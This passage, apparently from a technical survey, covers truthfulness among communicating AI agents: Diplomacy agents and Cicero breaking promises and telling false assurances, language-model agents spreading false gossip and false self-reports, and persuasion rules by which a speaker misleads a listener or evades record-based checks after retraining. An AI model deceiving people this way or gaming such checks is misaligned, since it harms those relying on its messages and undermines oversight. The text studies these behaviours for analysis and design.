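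With the best thresholds, the Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its contracts for exact moves. In games where it broke a peace contract, it first did so on turn 82 of 101, on average. For exact-move contracts, the average was turn 93 of 110. The scout in the ten-site example also lies late, once little future trust remains. Kramár and colleagues note that human players, too, sometimes keep their promises until a decisive betrayal late in the game.

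A percentage of contracts gives every contract the same weight, so it can hide a betrayal that decides the game. The Learned Deviator won about 53% of the games in which it broke a contract, compared with the 14% it would win under an even split among seven players. But it broke contracts when retaliation looked weak, which often means it was already ahead, so the figure doesn't show how much the betrayal improved its chance of winning.

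The agents learned very little of this behaviour during the experiment. Their neural networks had learned to play from human games and reinforcement learning, but Kramár and colleagues then froze them. The researchers wrote the rules for negotiating, breaking contracts, refusing to deal and sanctioning, and optimised only the two thresholds, using a grid search. The experiment shows that honesty is nearly the best policy within this small family of strategies, but not that agents free to learn any strategy would discover honesty or learn to punish dishonesty.

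Sanctions also disadvantage the agent that imposes them, so an agent that cares only about winning would prefer to leave the punishment to others. If enough agents did so, breaking contracts would benefit deviators again. Kramár and colleagues examined agents that could stop sanctioning or start deviating themselves, and found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was only close to an equilibrium. In their experiments, a deviator's record did not carry over from one game to the next. They suggest that playing many games against the same opponents could help.

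Kramár and colleagues also measured broken promises, which are not always lies. A speaker lies if it already intends to break a promise when making it, but not if it means the promise and later finds a better move. All the deviators negotiated exactly as the contract-keepers did, and the Conditional Deviator considered breaking a contract only when it came to move. When Kramár and colleagues describe communication with the Learned Deviator as almost entirely truthful, they mean that it nearly always did what it had agreed to do. Sanctions can deter both kinds of broken promise because they depend on the move, whatever the speaker intended.

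### Cicero's messages and its plans

Cicero, a program that Meta built to play Diplomacy with people, bases each message on its plan at that moment but can change that plan afterwards. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, reports that Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022. It sent 5,277 messages, scored more than twice the human players' average, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

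A planning program predicts what every player will do and picks Cicero's moves. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then writes a message based on those moves and the moves Cicero should encourage the other player to make. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with Austria's help, for example, the message might ask Austria for support there. Other programs then filter out messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would be bad strategy.

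To train the language model, Bakhtin and colleagues needed to know which moves each human message implied. Players' actual moves were a poor guide, because some players had lied and others had changed their plans. The researchers therefore used a lie detector to select exchanges that seemed sincere, and trained a second model on those exchanges to predict moves from dialogue. That model labelled every message in the training data with the moves it implied, as though the conversation had ended there. From these labels, the language model learned to write what a sincere player with a given plan would write.

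Bakhtin and colleagues state that basing messages on Cicero's planned moves "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate". They acknowledge that Cicero may reveal an attack to its victim, a risk the filters help limit. In 126 test situations, experts judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its planned moves, compared with 83% for a version given the board position but not the plan.

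This design makes lies about the current turn less likely but still allows other kinds of deception. Cicero revises its plan whenever it sends or receives a message and plays the latest version, so a promise that was sincere when Cicero sent it can be false by the time the units move. The design also does less to keep promises about later turns truthful, because the language model receives moves for those turns from a model that imitates human players. Those promises reflect what a person might do rather than what Cicero has decided. Finally, a filter that blocks messages that reveal Cicero's plans can lead it to communicate selectively, saying nothing false but leaving out a planned attack.

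Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed the honesty claim in their 2023 survey of AI deception, using transcripts of Cicero's games. Playing France in one game, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero had planned against England before offering it protection. In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes and later told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

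Basing Cicero's messages on its planned moves did not protect against the excuse about the phone call, because the excuse had nothing to do with moves. A language model trained on people's conversations will sometimes make human excuses. The false assurance in the North Sea case is more serious because it served a strategy. The order of the messages is strong evidence of deception, but only a record of Cicero's internal plans could show whether its intended moves contradicted the assurance at the time.

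*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) examined about two dozen new games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed the people but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. Its success therefore seems to come more from tactics than from communication, so its league results are weak evidence that honest messages win games.

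### Reputation among language-model agents

In Diplomacy, only the victim of a broken contract punished the agent that broke it. Gossip lets agents respond to how a stranger has treated others, but agents can also lie when they gossip.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests a system of this kind, RepuNet, with 20 agents played by the language model GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent describes its partner's reputation in words, scores it from −1 to 1 and decides whether to stay connected. It can also gossip to an agent of its choice. The listener rates the gossip's credibility, taking into account the gossiper's reputation and how much past gossip it has judged unreliable. The agents follow prompts and receive no training.

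The first of three tasks was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two agents gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. In the second, agents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme that was inconvenient for them but good for the community. In the third, one agent proposed how to divide the returns on an investment, and could break the agreement once the other had paid in. The table gives the average cooperation rate in the last five rounds, over five runs.

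| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation accounts for almost all of RepuNet's improvement, and gossip adds only two to four percentage points. Agents could choose partners and cut off bad ones, so a record of direct experience was already useful without gossip. RepuNet also worked with other models in the prisoner's dilemma, raising cooperation from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

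These figures measure how agents acted, not whether their messages were true. The investment task comes closest to measuring honesty, because cooperation there includes keeping an agreement. Ren and colleagues found that about 90% of the gossip was positive in tone, but tone doesn't show whether the gossip was accurate. Agents that mostly praise one another may also fail to warn others about a defector, which would be consistent with the small benefit of gossip.

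### When gossip is the only record

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents with almost no direct experience of one another. In the main game, nine agents take turns as donor and recipient, and no pair meets twice. A donor can pay 1 to give the recipient 5. The recipient then posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Other agents see the message but not the donor's action.

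If donors help only recipients with a clean record, and recipients report truthfully, an agent that always donates can expect

−1 + 5δ − δ² + 5δ³ − … = (5δ − 1) / (1 − δ²)

An agent that refuses gets a bad record and earns 0 from then on, so donating is at least as good as refusing when δ is 1/5 or more. This threshold is much lower than the scout's 0.77, because an agent that gives up 1 now can expect to receive 5 in the next round.

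In the proof, a recipient's message affects how others treat the donor but not how they treat the recipient, so the recipient earns the same whether the message is honest or not. Honest gossip is an equilibrium only because recipients gain nothing by lying, and they would gain something if they wanted to protect a friend or harm a competitor. It is also an equilibrium for every donor to refuse to donate.

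The table shows how often agents donated. Zhu and colleagues stopped every game after 36 rounds. They told the agents in the first two columns that the game would continue indefinitely, and told the agents in the last column when it would end.

| Model | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
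| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |

Most of the models behave as the theory predicts, including the collapse of cooperation when they know which round is last. Some also respond to the discount factor. The reasoning version of DeepSeek never donated at a discount factor of 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.2, but donated 80% of the time at 0.5 and always at 0.99. GPT-4o mini always donated at both 0.1 and 0.5, so its cooperation isn't evidence that reputation was restraining it.

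The prompts described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. In the main tests, they also explained how to check whether changing strategy would benefit the agent. Leaving out that explanation made little difference to the strongest models. Like the earlier tests of prompted models, the experiment provides little evidence about what models would learn by trial and error.

The gossip was sometimes dishonest. In one example, a recipient played by Gemini praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had given nothing. In another, a recipient played by Qwen accused a generous donor of defecting and urged others to withhold help. Zhu and colleagues charted the tone of messages about each kind of action, and the chart shows that agents usually praised donations, but they did not report how often the gossip was false.

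Honesty was measured in a variation where donors could also report on themselves. The reasoning version of DeepSeek always donated and always said so, so its reports don't show whether it would admit a refusal. Qwen never donated and admitted this only 36% of the time. LLaMA donated in 15% of rounds and reported truthfully in 15%, which is what would happen if it claimed to have donated every time. Kimi donated in 22% and reported truthfully in 49%, so if it always reported its donations correctly, it admitted about a third of its refusals.

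These three models also cooperated much less with self-reports, although recipients could still contradict a false claim. Donations fell from 69% in the main test to 0% for Qwen, from 94% to 15% for LLaMA, and from 73% to 22% for Kimi. Qwen's explanation in one round was that nobody had a record yet, so later agents might not know whom to believe. The exact size of these drops is uncertain because each model had only five runs and results varied widely between runs.

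Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that never donated, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and gave less to agents that kept refusing to donate. But the attackers could not change their names. If they could, each new name would have a clean record, and donors following the rule in the proof would help them again.

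## Speakers that commit in advance to a rule for what they reveal

Reputation keeps a speaker honest only while the speaker values future trust more than what it would gain by lying. If a speaker instead commits to a disclosure rule before it sees the facts, listeners can believe it even in a single encounter. The scout would benefit from such a commitment, but it would not choose an honest rule.

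### The scout's best rule

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) explains the idea with a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor wants convictions, whether or not the defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict only the guilty, who make up 30% of defendants. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and must then report the full outcome. With these numbers, the prosecutor faces the same problem as the scout.

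Suppose the scout commits to saying "visit" at every good site and at a share x of the bad ones, and the listener knows this. After "visit", the probability that the site is good is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

This is at least 0.5, enough for the listener to visit, when x is at most 3/7. With x = 3/7, the scout says "visit" at 60% of sites, and half of those are good. The scout earns 0.6 per site, twice what it would earn by being honest. The listener gains 1 on half its visits and loses 1 on the other half, so it averages 0, the same as without a scout.

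No other rule gives the scout a higher reward. The listener's beliefs must average 0.3 over all the messages it receives, and it visits a site only when its belief is at least 0.5, so it can't visit more than 60% of sites.

At a belief of exactly 0.5, the listener is indifferent between visiting and not visiting. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that the result usually doesn't depend on the listener breaking this tie in the scout's favor. If the scout says "visit" at 40% of bad sites instead of 43%, the listener's belief rises to 0.52. The listener then strictly prefers to visit, and the scout still earns 0.58.

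However, the scout must be unable to break its rule. If it could say "visit" when the rule requires "stay away", the two agents would be back in the babbling equilibrium.

### In what sense the rule is truthful

The listener knows the rule and draws the right conclusion from each message. Of the sites it believes have a 0.5 probability of being good, half are good. The scout therefore doesn't mislead the listener on average.

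The scout's message "visit" is bad advice half the time. If the scout said "good" instead, it would be lying at 30% of all sites. It would also be deceiving the listener at those sites under Sobel's definition, because "stay away" would have left the listener closer to the truth. The messages remove about 32% of the listener's uncertainty, measured by mutual information, but don't improve its payoff.

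Commitment thus makes the scout's messages credible without making them honest. A designer who chose the rule could require the scout to be completely honest, and both agents would then average 0.3. Giving the speaker and listener more similar interests is not a reliable substitute, since Kamenica and Gentzkow find that this can reduce how much the speaker reveals under commitment.

### Facts that a speaker can hide but not forge

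When a speaker can hide facts but not invent them, its silence is evidence even if it has not committed to a rule in advance, as in the earlier case of the scout that could not lie. The same reasoning applies when there are more than two possible facts.

Suppose sites have grades from 1 to 4, all equally common, and the scout wants the listener to think as highly of each site as possible. It can show a certificate of the grade or say nothing. If it never showed certificates, silence would suggest an average grade of 2.5, so it would do better to show the certificate at sites graded 3 or 4. Silence would then mean a grade of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so the scout would also show the certificate at sites graded 2. That leaves only sites graded 1, so the listener can infer the grade from silence.

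This reasoning fails when the listener doesn't know whether the scout has anything to hide. Suppose that 60% of sites are good, so the listener visits by default, and that the scout has proof of a site's quality only 30% of the time. If the scout shows good news and hides bad news, its silence lowers the listener's probability that the site is good to 0.42/0.82, or about 0.51. The listener still visits, so the scout gets a visit at every site without making a false statement.

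A speaker can also be selective earlier, when it chooses what to find out. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the prosecutor does just as well if it can hide test results but not forge them, as long as the judge knows which tests it ran. The scout could openly choose an instrument that reads "good" at every good site and at 3/7 of the bad ones, then report each reading accurately. It would earn 0.6, and a designer who compared its reports with its readings would find no discrepancy.

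The listener also has to know how many tests the scout can run. If the scout can secretly test each site twice, with independent errors, and report only the better reading, it can show a "good" reading at 67% of bad sites, and the listener would stop visiting. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds that when a speaker can run several experiments, each favourable result has to be stronger evidence to persuade the listener. In the scout example, an instrument that misreads only 24% of bad sites would bring the scout's earnings back to 0.6.

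### Advice that the listener gains by following

An obedience constraint is a condition on the speaker's rule. For each recommendation, a listener that knows the rule must do at least as well by following it as by taking any other action:

Σ P(s) × φ(a | s) × [r(s, a) − r(s, b)] ≥ 0

The sum runs over the possible facts s, each with probability P(s). The speaker recommends action a with probability φ(a | s) when the fact is s, r is the listener's reward, and b is any other action. For the scout's "visit" recommendation, the condition is 0.3 − 0.7x ≥ 0, so x can be at most 3/7, as before.

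A designer can require a margin above zero, so that the listener gains something by following the advice.

| Required margin | Bad sites where the scout says "visit" | How often "visit" is good advice | Scout's average payoff | Listener's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 50% | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 29% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 14% | 75% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

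The payoffs in each row add up to 0.6, because every visit to a bad site gives the scout 1 and takes 1 from the listener. The two agents are in effect dividing a fixed sum, so the result depends on which one can commit. If the listener could commit to ignoring any scout whose rule is not completely honest, the scout would choose an honest rule, since 0.3 is better than nothing. In *Information Bargaining*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) model persuasion as this kind of negotiation, in which the listener can also commit.

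Limiting the listener's actions can also help the listener. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) gives the example of a professor who praises two students equally until an employer says that it can interview only one. The professor then admits that one is a bit stronger. Su and colleagues prove that with two possible facts and two actions, tighter limits never hurt the listener, provided that the speaker also prefers each action to fit the facts or is indifferent. Tighter limits can hurt the listener when there are three possible facts.

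Suppose the scout's listener can visit only 30% of sites. If the scout values a visit to a good site even slightly more than a visit to a bad one, its best rule is to be completely honest.

### Learning a disclosure rule

These results assume that the speaker can calculate its best rule and that the listener knows that rule. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead has both agents learn by trial and error. In the paper's games, the speaker knows something the listener needs to know, and only the listener's actions affect the rewards.

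Lin and colleagues changed the speaker's training in two ways. An ordinary policy-gradient method simply reinforces messages that lead to high rewards. Their method, the signalling gradient, adds a term for the listener's response:

speaker's update = average of W(s, a) × [∇ log φ(m | s) + ∇ log π(a | m)]

W(s, a) is the speaker's expected reward when the listener takes action a in situation s. φ is the probability that the speaker sends message m, and π is the probability that the listener then takes action a. ∇ stands for the change to the speaker's network that would most increase the quantity written after it. Computing the second term requires access to the listener's network during training.

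Lin and colleagues argue that the ordinary estimate is biased because it leaves out this term. But if the listener's network is fixed, the ordinary estimate is already correct on average, since the reward reflects how the listener responded to the message. The extra term may help mainly by making the estimate less noisy.

The other change is a learned obedience constraint. If each message recommends one action, the listener can only obey or ignore it, and early in training, when the advice is almost random, the listener learns to ignore it. Lin and colleagues therefore let messages describe the situation instead. They require that the listener do at least as well by responding to the message it received as by responding as if it had received a different one. The training program estimates whether this holds and, when it doesn't, penalises the speaker by an amount that depends on a weight,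 λ.

The first game, Recommendation Letter, is almost identical to the scout example, with the same payoffs. A professor recommends students to an employer, and a third of the students are strong. Lin and colleagues ran each method at least 15 times, and the methods reached three different outcomes.

| Training method | What the agents learned | Professor's payoff in theory | Employer's payoff in theory |
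|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient or signalling gradient, without the constraint | The employer ignores the letters | 0 | 0 |
| DIAL, an older method that trains the speaker to help the listener | Honest letters | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Either gradient method, with the constraint | The professor recommends all strong students and almost half the weak ones | Just under 0.67 | Just above 0 |

In this game, the obedience constraint, not the signalling gradient, kept the letters useful. Under the constraint, the professor learned to exaggerate only as much as the employer would tolerate. When the constraint was absent, the professor's pursuit of its own reward made the letters worthless, as the theory of cheap talk predicts.

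In the second game, Reaching Goals, a listener moves around a small grid looking for a green apple that it can't see. The speaker can see the green apple and a red one, but earns a reward only when the listener reaches the red one. The signalling gradient was essential for good results in this game. The speaker earned less when the listener could see more for itself.

Lin and colleagues measured honesty in the letter game as the gap between how often the professor sends the symbol 1 for strong students and how often it sends it for weak ones:

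honesty = | φ(1 | strong) − φ(1 | weak) |

The score runs from 0, when the letters reveal nothing, to 1, when they reveal everything. In theory, the professor's best rule scores about 0.5. Honesty rose with the constraint's required margin and with the penalty weight, until the margin reached about 0.15 or the weight about 3.75. These values are specific to this game, but the trend matches the scout's table.

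The formula measures informativeness, not literal truth, so a professor that always lied would also score 1. It uses the absolute value because the symbol 1 came to mean "strong" in some training runs and "weak" in others.

### Where the commitment went

Lin and colleagues say their method drops the commitment assumption because the speaker never announces a rule. Instead, the listener learns the speaker's habits from experience, and the speaker accounts for how the listener responds. Lin and colleagues also note that a listener that cares about future rewards could refuse to hire anyone for a while to force more honest recommendation letters.

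But something still has to stop the speaker from lying more often. In these experiments, the training program does this with the obedience constraint and the penalty, which the designer adds and the speaker can't remove. In effect, the designer makes the commitment on the speaker's behalf.

Lin and colleagues expect the trained speaker to persuade any rational, self-interested listener. But a new listener has no experience of this speaker and did not see how the designer trained it, so the listener needs some other reason to believe that the speaker follows the rule that training was meant to produce.

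### Language models that know the speaker's rule

In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) applied the theory to language models that write and read whole letters. They represented each agent's strategy as a set of instructions in its prompt, such as what tone to use or how much detail to include, and did not retrain the models. In each round, another model proposed new instructions that would do well against the other agent's current mix of strategies. The search ended when neither agent could find an improvement.

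Li and colleagues imitated commitment by copying the speaker's main instructions into the listener's prompt. They turned the obedience constraint into a penalty based on the listener's predicted action. Because the models were safety-trained and reluctant to mislead, the researchers also scored how well each message hid the facts and had the speaker revise it.

The first of the three tasks was the recommendation letter. In the second, the prosecutor chose which existing evidence to present to the judge. In the third, police announced where they were patrolling, and drivers decided where to speed.

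When the program reduced each message to a clear yes or no, the models roughly reproduced the theoretical solutions. Speakers reported strong students and guilty defendants truthfully and misreported some weak students and innocent defendants. After ten rounds of search, the remaining gain from changing strategy was about 0.1, which is not negligible given that even complete honesty is worth only 0.33 to the employer. Performance was slightly worse when messages stayed as free text.

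The penalty for breaking the obedience constraint had a large effect on how often speakers lied, but telling the listener the speaker's instructions had little effect. Li and colleagues suggest that speakers who need a reputation become committed even if the listener doesn't see their instructions. That explanation doesn't fit well, because the test used single encounters. A simpler explanation is that the search had already adapted the listener's strategy to the speaker's, so the listener gained little from reading the instructions.

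In a five-round version, the listener remembered earlier rounds. Speakers were mostly honest at the start of the search, then discovered that lying benefited them. The listener retaliated, and by the end of the search the speakers lied fairly rarely. Li and colleagues compare this to bargaining, because the listener can make any rule worthless by ignoring the messages.

*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) argues that speakers in open-ended conversations can rarely commit to a rule in advance. In the paper, the persuader instead explains its rule to the listener during the conversation. The listener then knows what the rule is supposed to be, but the explanation is itself cheap talk. A scout could announce the 3/7 rule and then say "visit" at every site.

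*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this risk in three frontier language models. The models played six repeated games in which each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the announcements that agents broke had already contradicted their private plans. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, which led to payoff gaps that lasted all ten rounds.

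### When the rule binds only some of the time

A speaker can also be only partly committed to its rule, following it some of the time. For example, a platform might usually apply a fixed recommendation policy but sometimes override it. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (Zhang and Li, 2026) studies a listener that can't tell whether the speaker followed its rule when it sent a given message.

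Suppose the scout's rule binds with probability ρ, and otherwise the scout says whatever suits it, which is always "visit". Even if the rule is completely honest, the listener hears "visit" at a share 1 − ρ of bad sites. Following the advice is still worthwhile for the listener only if this share is at most 3/7, so ρ must be at least 4/7, or about 57%.

| Chance that the rule binds | Bad sites where the best rule says "visit" | Bad sites where the listener hears "visit" | Scout's average payoff |
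|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43% | 43% | 0.6 |
| 80% | 29% | 43% | 0.6 |
| 57% | 0% | 43% | 0.6 |
| Below 57% | no rule works | – | 0 |

As commitment weakens to the threshold, the scout's payoff stays at 0.6, because it can commit to a more honest rule to offset the lies it tells when the rule doesn't bind. Below the threshold, the listener stops visiting and the scout's payoff falls to 0. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (2022) finds similar sudden drops, and also cases where weaker commitment helps the listener. In the scout example, the listener's average payoff is 0 at every level of commitment. If the listener insisted on gaining 0.1 per site, the rule would have to bind at least 71% of the time.

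The listener may not know the rule either, so Zhang and Li have a trusted certifier publish a sample of past recommendations together with the facts. The speaker can't influence the sample. The listener starts with a list of policies the speaker might have and uses the sample to update how likely each one is. The channel opens only if, given those probabilities, following every possible recommendation would benefit the listener. Zhang and Li prove that once a sample passes this test, neither side can gain by departing from the expected behaviour.

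In one of Zhang and Li's examples, two policies are equally likely. The true one recommends the right action 85% of the time, and the other 35% of the time. By their formula, 36 records are enough for at least a 95% chance that the channel opens. A listener without a list of candidate policies needs more records, and the number grows with the inverse square of its margin. If the listener gains half as much from the advice, it needs about four times as many records.

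The theorem describes what happens once someone has installed such a policy. It doesn't show that a self-interested speaker would agree to install it, and it doesn't cover a speaker that can behave well to build the record.

### Making a learned rule believable

Outside AI, commitment usually comes from institutions. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention a US Supreme Court ruling that requires prosecutors to disclose evidence favouring the accused, and medical journals that accept a trial only if its researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. The closest equivalent for a trained speaker is to publish its policy and stop changing it.

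*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews research on agents that can read one another's source code. In theory, such agents can cooperate once each can prove that the other will cooperate. But the proofs can be fragile, and agents that can simulate one another may also gain new ways to make threats. A neural network is harder to read than source code because its weights don't directly show how often it will lie.

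*From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (2025) proposes that each agent publish a signed statement of its policy and keep a tamper-resistant log of its actions. The agent also publishes a hash of the statement, a short code that stops matching if anyone alters the text. A matching hash proves that the statement is unchanged, but not that the agent's network follows it. The log can reveal a breach if someone also records the facts.

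A long record is more direct evidence, but the scout's best rule is hard to learn from one. Suppose the listener looks at the last 100 sites where the scout said "visit" and follows the advice only if at least half were good. Under the 3/7 rule, the scout would fail this test by chance about 46% of the time and average about 0.32. If it said "visit" at only 2/7 of bad sites, it would fail about 2% of the time and average 0.49. The scout therefore does better by being more honest when the listener has to learn its rule from experience. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies this trade-off and computes rules that do significantly better than the standard one in this setting.

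The listener can also check a rule by counting messages, without knowing the facts. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) call a rule credible if the speaker can't profit by changing which facts lead to which message while sending each message as often as before. They prove that every rule is credible if the speaker's payoff doesn't depend on the facts, as with the scout. For instance, if the listener accepts "visit" at no more than 30% of sites, the scout gains nothing by recommending bad sites in place of good ones.

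Under the quota, the speaker also loses nothing by lying, since it would earn just as much by picking 30% of sites at random. A small reward for visits to good sites makes honesty strictly better. The quota has to cover many sites, because the number of good ones in a short series varies. The designer also needs to know roughly what share of sites are good.

Promises of compensation are another form of commitment. In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026), the speaker or the listener commits to payments before the facts are known, and someone verifies the facts after the listener has acted. Having to pay slightly more than 1 for each false "visit" would keep the scout honest, as a fine of that size does when every lie is discovered. If the scout chose its own promise, it could offer 4/7 for every visit to a bad site and reveal nothing. The listener would then be only just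 willing to visit every site, and the scout would again average 0.6.

Retraining undermines most of these assurances. Zhang and Li assume that the listener will face the same policy that produced the record, but a developer can publish a good record and then train the scout further on visits alone. If the listener still relies on the old record, the new scout can send "visit" in every case, leaving the listener worse off. A record is evidence only about the version that produced it, so the listener needs a way to confirm that it is still dealing with that version.

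Counting messages would expose this change quickly, because under the 3/7 rule the chance of hearing "visit" at ten sites in a row is only 0.6%. A retrained scout that said "visit" as often as before would go undetected, but it would gain nothing from the change. This protection depends on the scout valuing all visits equally. If it valued visits to some bad sites more than visits to others, retraining could teach it to recommend those sites more often without changing how often it says "visit" overall.

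A developer that wants to keep improving the speaker could commit to the training procedure instead of a fixed policy. The developer would keep the obedience constraint in every training run and publish a new certified record for each version. Listeners would have to trust the developer to follow that procedure, or have someone inspect the training.
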